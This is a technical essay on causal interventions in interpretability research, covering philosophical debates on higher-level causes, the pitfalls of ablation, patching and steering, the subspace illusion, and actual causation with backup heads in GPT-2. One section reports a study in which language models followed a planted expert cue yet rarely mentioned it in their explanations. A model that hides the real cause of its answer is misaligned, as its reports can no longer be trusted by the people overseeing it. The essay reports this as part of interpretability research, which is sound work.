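The third step combines causal relations from different models. Gebharter and Sekatskaya's version of the theory allows this because it counts a variable as a cause if any acceptable model shows it to be one, and it defines interventions using causation in this sense. Weslake's definition blocks the argument because it considers only paths in models that contain B₁. The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether a path should count against an intervention on B₁ when no model can include both the path and B₁.

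### Realisers that leave the variable open

Gebharter and Sekatskaya's own solution is to weaken supervenience. In the usual, strict sense, the realiser completely determines the higher-level value. In their probabilistic sense, it may only make some values more likely than others. For any two values m and m′ of the higher-level variable M, there must be some value p of the lower-level variable P such that

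Pr(p | m) ≠ Pr(p | m′).

Each value of M also needs at least one realiser. In their example, M has two values and P has four, and the probability of m₁ is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on the value of P. P's first value is compatible with both m₁ and m₂, so someone could change M from m₁ to m₂ while P kept that value. The second path is then avoidable, and M can be a cause.

If changing M changes a physical effect while P stays the same, then P is not sufficient for that effect, which contradicts the view that physical causes are sufficient for physical effects. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept that one would have to give up either this kind of mental causation or the sufficiency of physical causes. They add that mental properties might instead affect only other mental properties.

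Their solution doesn't apply to B₁ as defined here, because H₁ and H₂ determine its value with certainty. It can seem to apply if a researcher leaves out some of the realisers. Suppose all four combinations of the first two inputs are equally likely and the researcher records only H₁. When H₁ is 0, the pair is equal two-thirds of the time. The researcher could then change B₁ without changing H₁, and the answer might change too. But this would be the effect of the unrecorded H₂, so it wouldn't show that B₁ has any influence beyond the activations.

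### Meanings that depend on more than the activations

Weslake points out that many theories of the mind don't fit Kim's picture, in which the physical state that realises a mental state is also sufficient for the mental state's effects. On these theories, what a thought is about depends partly on the person's surroundings, while brain activity alone is enough to move the body. Similarly, what a pocket calculator's internal states mean depends on the states themselves and on how people interpret them.

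If people keep their interpretation fixed, the meaning of a calculator's state can change only if the state changes, which may change what appears on the display. The interventionist test then counts the meaning as a cause of the output, but Weslake thinks it isn't one. The same test correctly counts air as a cause of a match lighting. Removing the oxygen removes the air and stops the match from lighting, although removing the other gases instead would make no difference. Weslake concedes that interventionism doesn't explain why air is a cause and a calculator's meanings are not.

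The equality network has the same structure as the calculator if its inputs are codes for objects. Suppose 0 and 1 stand for two shapes, so that H₁ and H₂ indicate whether the shapes match. If people decide that the same numbers stand for two faces instead, the units indicate whether the faces match, but the activations and the answer don't change. Overwriting the units can therefore show that "these two numbers are equal" affects the answer, but not that the answer depends on the numbers standing for shapes.

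### When the realisers have different effects

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, "unequal" has two realisers, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the same effect on the answer, so it doesn't matter how a researcher sets B₁ to "unequal".

In *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, List and Menzies (2008) argue that in some cases the higher-level variable is the cause and its realiser is not. On their account, a property causes an effect if it makes a difference to it, which means that the effect would be present if the property were present and absent if the property were absent. They test both conditions in the possible situations most similar to the actual one.

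On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal and the network answers "agree". If the first pair were equal, the answer would be "disagree", so the inequality makes a difference. If the units were not at (1, 0), they might be at (0, 1), and the answer would still be "agree". In that case the inequality is a cause but not the particular setting. But if the most similar alternative to (1, 0) is (0, 0), the setting makes a difference too. List and Menzies conclude that whether a realiser excludes the higher-level property is contingent.

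Like proportionality, this works better as advice about which description is more informative than as a condition on causes, since changing (1, 0) to (0, 0) does change the answer. Woodward doesn't make proportionality a condition of causation, so he can count both as causes. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) defends an approach that partly differs from theirs.

With larger inputs, the realisers of "unequal" have different effects, because the network fails when one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. Setting B₁ to "unequal" is then an ambiguous intervention, and B₁ does not meet Woodward's requirement that a higher-level value have nearly the same effect however it comes about. It also fails List and Menzies's first condition if differences this large are among the most similar possibilities. Restricting "unequal" to differences from 1 to 199 would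 solve the problem as long as the second pair differs by 1. But if the second pair differed by 100, a first pair of (200, 0) would give "agree", even though the restriction excludes it. A variable defined only by the first pair therefore can't give a definite result for all inputs.

Weslake's example of the match suggests that Woodward's requirement may be too strict. If air is absent because the oxygen is missing, the match can't light, but it still can if only the other gases are missing. Even so, it seems right that the presence of air helped to light the match. For a network, this is a reason for researchers to state the range of realisers they tested, rather than reject B₁ because of one unusual setting.

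### What a researcher may claim

Suppose a researcher studies a network using only 0s and 1s as inputs. The researcher runs it on (1, 0, 1, 0), overwrites H₁ and H₂ with (0, 0), and sees the answer change from "agree" to "disagree".

| View | Is this an intervention on B₁? | What the researcher may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward's 2003 definition, as Baumgartner applies it | No, only on the units | Changing the units changed the answer |
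| Woodward's revised definition | Yes, with H₃ and H₄ fixed | Making the first pair equal changed the answer, and so did changing the units |
| Weslake | Yes, in a model without the units | Making the first pair equal changed the answer; a separate model can show the effect of the units |
| List and Menzies | Their test compares possible situations instead | The inequality made the answer "agree"; the setting (1, 0) did too only if no other unequal setting would have replaced it |
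| Gebharter and Sekatskaya | No, because the units completely determine B₁ | Changing the units changed the answer |

Since the views differ only about B₁, a researcher can avoid the dispute by writing, "We set the two units to the values they have when the first pair is equal, and the answer changed to 'disagree'." The researcher can also reasonably say that B₁ caused the change if the paper defines B₁ by those units and doesn't count its effect as an addition to theirs.

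## Intervening on one variable without moving others

A researcher who overwrites H₁ and H₂ in the equality network knows exactly what the experiment changed. It is easier to change too much in a language model, where a careless intervention on one variable can move another even if the two are distinct and could be set separately. This violates Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through its target. Whether an experiment meets that requirement depends on the value the researcher writes in and the direction in which the intervention moves the activation.

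### Six interventions on one head

Suppose a head's output is a single number, a, which is 3 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half. Two later neurons read it, and the output Y depends on all three:

M = max(0, a − 4)

N = max(0, 2 − a)

Y = a + 3M + 5N

When a is 5, M is 1 and N is 0, so Y is 8. When a is 3, both neurons are 0 and Y is 3. N is never active on a normal prompt. The table shows what each kind of intervention does to a run in which a is 5.

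| Intervention | Value of a | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Resampling ablation | 3 or 5, at random | 5.5 on average | −2.5 |
| Patching from a run where a is 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Path patching, direct route to Y | 3 for Y, 5 for M and N | 6 | −2 |
| Path patching, route through M | 3 for M, 5 for N and Y | 5 | −3 |
| Steering by +2 | 7 | 16 | +8 |

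All of these interventions leave everything computed before the head unchanged, and all except path patching let everything after it respond to the new value.

Zero ablation raises Y by activating N, which is otherwise inactive, so the head only appears to lower the output. As in the three-node network, the result shows only what would happen at zero. Mean ablation keeps a near its usual size and removes the differences between prompts, so it supports the claim that the output depends on how a differs from its average. But a never takes the value 4 either, and the output at the average value, 4, is not the average output, 5.5. Resampling ablation uses only values that occur on real prompts. It supports a claim about the average effect of replacing a with its value from another prompt, so researchers should report which prompts they drew from.

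Patching uses a source run the researcher chose, so it supports a claim about one particular contrast. Here the effect is the same size in both directions, because patching a 5 into a run where a is 3 raises Y by 5. The two directions can give different results when another component matters. If a model answers "Mary" only when heads A and B are both active, copying A's output from a successful run into a failed one won't restore the answer, but copying it from the failed run into the successful one will break it. If either head is enough, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction could mistake either case for a head that acts alone or one that does nothing, depending on the direction.

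Path patching changes the head's output for only one later component. It supports claims about routes, such as that 3 of the 5 units of effect go through M. This requires putting the network in a state that no normal run produces, in which M responds to one value of *a* and the output responds to another.

Steering adds a fixed amount to an activation, usually a multiple of the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt. Adding 2 when a is 3 keeps a within its normal range and raises Y by 5, but adding 2 when a is 5 takes a outside that range and raises Y by 8. Steering is evidence that the added amount changes the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what the head does without steering.

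### The subspace illusion

Patching along one direction changes less of an activation than patching all of it, but it can still affect the output through a unit that neither run used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

A network with three hidden units is enough to produce it. Units h₁ and h₃ each equal the input, h₂ is always 0, and the output is h₂ + h₃, so the input affects the output only through h₃. Unit h₁ is disconnected, which means that changing it has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, which means that it never varies on normal inputs, although changing it would change the output.

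On an input of 0 the hidden units are (0, 0, 0), and on an input of 2 they are (2, 0, 2). A researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units' component along this direction is √2 in the second run and 0 in the first, so the patch adds √2 times the direction and changes the hidden units to (1, 1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, half the effect of changing the input from 0 to 2, although h₃ is still 0.

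Patching along this direction changes the output because the direction combines two units. The value along it differs between the runs because of h₁, and changing that value affects the output because of h₂. In Makelov and colleagues' version of the network, h₂ has a weight of 2 and the patch has the full effect.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output if h₂ has weight 1 | Output if h₂ has weight 2 |
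|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

With a weight of 2, a score based on outputs can't distinguish the last direction from h₃. The three units are distinct, and a researcher could set each one separately, but the patch changes two at once. One of these carries the information, and only the other changes the output.

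Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads and contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the name's position in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

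The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on later computation. To test for the illusion, the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that the matrix maps to zero and patched along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they kept the part that can affect three of the name-copying heads.

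| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8 | 0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The part of it that the three heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

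A figure above 100% in the middle column means the model favoured the wrong name on average. The direction in the stream works almost as well without the part that doesn't affect the heads, while the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so one can exist in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

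Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, in which the MLP does carry the name's position, along two directions whose effects cancel. The small network with weights of 1 can also be described this way, since in the source run the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 1 to the output and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −1. They think this explanation is less likely for GPT-2. They argue that almost every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a pair of directions, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task with effects that cancel out.

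### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. The group, which includes the developers of distributed alignment search, also argues that the test would reject even h₃, which both sides accept as a good direction.

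Their example uses the network in which h₂ has a weight of 2, so the output depends only on the hidden units' component along (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part from the run on 2 into the run on 0 gives an output of 0.4, only 20% of the effect of patching h₃.

This result depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, the patch gives (0, 0.8, 0.4) and an output of 2, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but that appears to be a mistake. However, the rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' case in this network, because the mixed direction has the same readable part and also passes. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so the network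 is too small for the test to separate the two. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would make the mixed direction play the role of h₃. In GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers, the test gave clearly different results for the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a direction that represents a variable accurately will often include a part that later layers ignore, because normal inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, including ignored ones. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely for having such a part, but it doesn't explain why removing that part should destroy most of the effect.

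They also question whether there was anything to explain. When they repeated the search, patching changed the answer as predicted 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find the variable. A patch can remove a large percentage of the logit difference while barely changing the output. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the logit difference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three components that each removed half the difference would together change it.

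Both groups find the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8, but they disagree about what a patch in the MLP means. On either view, moving the MLP's neurons along the patched direction lowers the model's preference for the right name. The claim that this MLP carries the name's position is poorly supported, and the most direct evidence against it is that patching the whole MLP has almost no effect.

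### Whether a successful edit shows where something is

The same problem arises when researchers try to find where a model stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing. They disrupted the subject of a prompt with noise, restored one internal state from a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The tracing identified the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. They then used a method called ROME to change facts by editing the weights of one MLP, and the edits worked best at the same token and in the middle layers. They took this agreement as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts. Later editing methods have relied on the same finding, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing in a two-layer model before choosing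 which layer to edit.

Hase and colleagues objected in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where causal tracing gives higher scores, that the model needs the edited component, or that editing another component would work less well. They also found in their experiments that causal tracing didn't help to predict which MLP layer would be best to edit.

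Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If the neurons' activations are x, the layer then adds an extra (b·x)a to the residual stream. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, changing the activations along a single direction, with the weights left alone, had nearly the same effect. When the researchers removed the part of that direction that W ignores, the intervention almost completely stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. So an edit of this kind can work by using a dormant pathway, and its success doesn't show that the layer stored the old fact. This isn't a defect in the edit, which is meant to change the model.

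In 2025, a study of truthfulness gave a stronger reason for doubt. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, began with an existing steering method for Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads whose probes do best. At every token the model generates, it then adds

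αθ = ασu

to each selected head's output. Here u points from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along u, and α sets the strength.

Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads was clearly better at making the answers both truthful and informative (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect. Alone, this result would seem to show that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

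But the same activations had determined both which heads to select and which vectors to add, so the vectors for the random heads may have been poor. The researchers therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the selected heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, and so did edits to many of the random sets. Among 24 single heads chosen at random, they found five where editing that head alone was just as effective. None of the five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

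Each of these edits adds a vector to the chosen heads, but the strength of the edit depends on a weighted sum of the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit to one head can therefore use information from the other heads. Wang and Veitch mention using a constant strength instead, which would have been a stricter test of whether a single head is enough.

Still, if edits at random places work as well, the success of an edit at the chosen place is no evidence that the behaviour depends on that place more than on others. This doesn't rule out that truthfulness has a location, because a trained edit can write in information that the head never carried. Such an edit shows what the later layers will respond to, but not where the model normally gets the information. Patching in values from real runs is a better way to investigate that.

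### Activations outside their normal range

A dormant unit never varies in normal runs, so a patch that moves it takes the network outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, examines how often interventions do this and when it matters.

Ordinary patching can push activations outside their normal range even when both runs are normal. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape of the normal region, enough patches of this kind will produce an activation outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because every combination of normal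 values is then also normal.

They also measured the effects of three methods in use: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three moved activations further from normal ones than normal activations typically are from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

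Moving other variables along with the intended one is harmless for some claims. If later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, making a positive value unusually large won't affect a claim about the model's answer. Similarly, a change that a matrix maps to zero doesn't affect the matrix's output. But it may still mislead a researcher who wants to know which weights produce that output, because the individual products of weights and inputs can change even if their sum doesn't.

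Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful case. A network reads an activation with four entries, x₁ to x₄, using three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Suppose a network answers "A" if any of its units u₁, u₂ and u₃ is active, and "B" otherwise. The normal activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A". However, it does so because u₃ is active, which never happens in a normal run, while u₁ and u₂ are still 0.

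The problem can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version, the network has a third answer, "C", and another input for the context. The patched run gives "A" when the context value is below 0.75. At 0.9 it gives "C", although no normal run gives "C" at that value. Someone who tested only lower values would miss the problem.

To check that the abnormal activation was responsible, Grant and colleagues move it back to the nearest mixture of normal A activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then 0, so the answer returns to "B". This supports their explanation but also shows a weakness in the remedy, because the corrected activation is the average of the two A activations and the network still doesn't classify it as A. An average of normal activations can therefore be abnormal, which is also a risk with mean ablation.

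The main remedy that Grant and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the search for a direction. For each patch, the method averages normal activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce, and it penalises the patched activation for differing from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to normal ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, the distance between the distributions of patched and normal activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes that the search had not used, though these tests used only small synthetic networks. The remedy is promising, but Grant and colleagues warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of activating a hidden pathway but do not eliminate it.

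### Controls that remove the variable's identity

An intervention can stay near the normal range and still change the output for a reason unrelated to the variable it is supposed to test. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposed comparing every effect with a variable-specific null, a control that repeats the same procedure at the same place but without the variable's identity. Only the excess over the control's effect counts as evidence for the variable.

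Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the cause of that answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of the time. Eftekharizadeh then tested three kinds of evidence for whether the cue still affected the computation of the explanation.

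| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kinds in the same layers | The top components recovered 1.85 times as much as random ones, below the required 2.0 |
| Copying states from the answer's run changes the explanation's next-token probabilities | States from a run with a different cue | The measured change was 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the other |
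| Erasing a direction that encodes the cue changes those probabilities | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction had 61% to 76% of the effect |

The second row shows why a control needs to differ only in the variable of interest. Copying in the states clearly had an effect, but nearly all of it would have occurred with either cue. After correction for prompt length, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

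For the third test, Eftekharizadeh compared the model's states on the same question with two different cues, and fitted an effect for each option letter to these differences. The difference between two letters' effects, scaled to length one, gives a direction v. The intervention then either erases a state's value along the direction,

h_new = h − (h·v)v,

or replaces it with the value from the run with the other cue. An effect of 1 means that the intervention changed the explanation's next-token probabilities as much as actually changing the cue would.

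The fitted effects predicted the differences between cues with R² between 0.94 and 0.97. But an intervention counted as evidence of use only if it met three conditions, all fixed before the final test. The interval for its effect had to exclude zero, the control had to account for less than half of that effect even at the top of the control's interval, and the control's effect had to be close to zero on the scale above.

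The models failed in different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing or replacing the cue had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it had about 0.01% of the effect of a real change of cue. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28%, and in all three repetitions it was larger than the effect of a random direction matched to the spread of the activations. A study with only that control would have reported a positive result, but the scrambled direction reproduced most of the effect.

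A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the researcher replaced the cue's value, but not when the researcher erased it. The size of the edits casts doubt on that pass. The cue's edits were about three times as large as those for the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those for the random one, so the cue's larger effect may simply reflect larger edits. Giving two directions the same length doesn't make the edits equal, because the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations vary along its direction.

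The scrambled control may be too strict. The scrambled direction is still a combination of real differences between cues, so erasing it may remove some information about the cue. If it does, part of the 61% to 76% could be a genuine effect. Eftekharizadeh notes that scrambling also changes which pairs of letters the fit compares, and calls the control a stress test. The intervention was at the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which may not be where the cue affects the explanation. Because the answer stayed fixed, changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer.

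The study is therefore weak evidence that the cue does not influence explanations, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not establish an influence. It is better evidence for the method, because it shows that a direction can encode a variable almost perfectly and outperform a random direction, yet still not outperform a control fitted in the same way.

### Checks to run

Most of these checks need only a few extra runs. Comparing a patched run with normal ones also requires data on normal activations, and the last two checks require training new edits or fitting new directions.

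| Check | What a failure looks like | What the researcher can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with zero, an average and values from other prompts | The effect changes sign or nearly disappears | The effect of the particular value used |
| Patch in both directions | Only one direction has an effect | That the activation is enough, or that it is needed, but not both |
| Patch the whole component as well as the direction | The direction has a large effect and the component has almost none | That moving activations along this direction changes the output |
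| Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, rescale the rest and patch again | Most of the effect disappears | The same |
| Compare the patched run with normal runs | A unit is active that no normal run activates | What the network does in that abnormal state |
| Repeat the patch in other contexts | An unrelated answer appears | An effect in the contexts tested |
| Train the same kind of edit at random places | The random edits work as well | That an edit here can control the behaviour |
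| Fit a direction to scrambled labels, and measure the size of every edit | The scrambled direction has most of the effect, or its edits are much smaller | That this intervention had an effect, but not that the named variable was responsible |

A researcher's claim about a variable can fail one of these checks and still be correct. For example, patching a whole component can have no effect because two real influences inside it cancel. The researcher would then have to find the direction for each influence and show that each has its own effect on normal runs.

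## Causes hidden by backup components

Intervening on a real cause can also have no effect if another component can do the same job. Ablating a head then leaves the answer unchanged, even if that head produced it in the normal run.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose two heads can each make a model answer "Mary". Let A be 1 if one head writes the name to the residual stream and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for the other head. The model answers "Mary" if either head writes the name, so

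output = max(A, B).

In overdetermination, heads A and B both write the name, and either alone would be enough. In preemption, only A writes it, but B would do so if A failed. The simplest rule for such a backup is B = 1 − A.

| Intervention | Output if both heads are normally 1 | Output if A is normally 1 and B = 1 − A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1, because B becomes 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 |
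| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, ablating either head alone suggests that neither matters, while ablating both shows that the model needs at least one of them. To distinguish the cases, the researcher must ablate A while holding B at its normal value. In preemption, B's normal value is 0, so neither head writes the name.

Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, A is not a cause of the answer in either case. This is hard to accept in preemption, where only head A wrote the name.

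### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), define the cause of a particular event in a way that handles both cases. Their idea is to look for dependence under changed circumstances, while limiting which changes count. Given a causal model and a particular run, X = x is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. X has the value x in the run, and the effect occurs.
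2. The other variables can be divided into those on the path from X to the effect and a remaining group, W. Under some setting of W, giving X a different value removes the effect. But if X keeps the value x, the effect still occurs when any of the variables in W take that setting, even if any of the variables on the path are put back to their actual values.
3. X is minimal. If X is a set of variables, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

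In the overdetermined case, suppose W contains only B, and B is set to 0. The output then equals A, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, B is a cause. In preemption, B is already 0, so the researcher only has to hold it there to show that A is a cause. B never wrote the name, so B's writing it is not a cause.

Minimality removes irrelevant details from causes. If dropping a lit match caused a forest fire, then without minimality, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

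### Why each rock needs its own variable

The second half of condition 2 matters in the earlier example of Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can. Suppose a model has only three variables: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), with BS = max(ST, BT). The two throws then have the same role in the model, so the definition counts both as causes.

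Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH) and one for whether Billy's does (BH):

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if Billy's throw is set to 0, the bottle shatters only if she throws. Showing that Billy's throw is a cause would require setting Suzy's throw to 0, so that his rock hits and shatters the bottle. But the definition also requires the bottle to shatter when BH (whether Billy's rock hits) is set back to its actual value, 0. The bottle doesn't shatter then, because neither rock hits it, so Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause.

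Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can identify the real cause in such cases only if some variable takes different values depending on which candidate was responsible. In court, that variable might be the side from which a bullet entered the victim. They also suggest that extra variables are likely to matter when they create a new path. Adding the two hits does this, because it creates a path from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only lengthens an existing path.

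Since Billy does throw, BH equals 1 − SH, just as B equals 1 − A. His throw corresponds to whatever enables head B to write the name, such as attending to "Mary". A researcher who records only where the two heads attend could mistake preemption for overdetermination, but recording what each head writes avoids this mistake.

Another way to separate the throws is to give the bottle variable three values: "intact", "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock". Halpern and Pearl say this borders on cheating, because the values already specify which throw was the cause. An output variable with the value "answered 'Mary' because of head A" would have the same problem.

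### When the pair is the cause

In the overdetermined case, the 2005 definition counts A and B each as a cause, but not the pair {A, B}, because either variable alone meets the first two conditions. Halpern and Pearl thought that minimality would always leave a single variable, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that, under the 2005 definition, a pair can be a cause in some other models.

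In 2015, Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* proposed a simpler rule, under which the variables in W may be held only at their actual values. The second half of condition 2 is then unnecessary, because keeping X at x and W at its actual values reproduces what happened. The last row of the table above is a test of this kind. In preemption, holding B at its actual value of 0 shows that A is a cause. In overdetermination, B's actual value is 1, so changing A alone makes no difference. Only changing both heads does, so the pair is the cause and each head is part of it.

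| Case | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads active, either enough | A is a cause, and so is B | The pair is the cause, and A and B are parts of it |
| Both heads active, both needed | A is a cause, and so is B | A is a cause, and so is B |
| A active, B a backup | A is the cause | A is the cause |

Both definitions require a cause to be minimal, so a paper can report either the two heads or the pair as causes, but not all three. If it reports the pair, the whole drop in the output is the pair's effect, and these ablations give no basis for dividing it between the heads.

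The modified definition seems better suited to ablation results, because it distinguishes cases where either head is enough from cases where both are needed. The 2005 definition can also count something as a cause when it made no difference. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only the first company's dumping is a cause under the modified definition, but the second company's is also a cause under the 2005 definition if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms. A researcher can overwrite a head's output with any value, so if an answer required a logit to reach some threshold, every head that raised the logit, however slightly, would count as a cause under the 2005 definition.

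Halpern's verdicts still depend on the choice of variables. Suppose three later neurons respond to heads A and B. One is active when only A writes the name, one when only B does, and one when both do. The model answers "Mary" if any of them is active. In a normal run, only the "both" neuron is active. If a researcher holds the other two at 0 and ablates A, the "both" neuron switches off and the answer disappears, so A is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result in a similar example about a forest fire, arguing that anyone who includes such variables cares how the effect came about. But the variables must be distinct from A and B. If "only B writes the name" just describes the two heads, a researcher cannot hold it at 0 while A is 0 and B is 1.

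### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They were looking for the circuit (the set of components that together account for a behaviour) that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. They called the heads that copy the right name to the output "name movers", and those that push against the right name "negative name movers". When they replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, the negative name movers weakened and other heads, the backup name movers, took over.

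Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they ablated the three main name movers, the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads to that gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which is the kind of test the modified definition requires. The gap fell by 0.57 more than in the first ablation, for a total drop of about 0.85, or three times as much.

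In GPT-2 small, the backups contributed something before the ablation, so the case isn't pure preemption, but they contributed much more afterwards, so it isn't pure overdetermination either.

According to Gong and colleagues, ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In four models, the separate effects of ablating the five strongest induction heads and ablating the rest of their group add up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. This happens when both parts are needed. For example, if the output is min(A, B) and both heads start at 1, ablating either head lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does ablating both. The separate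 effects then add up to 2, while the joint effect is 1.

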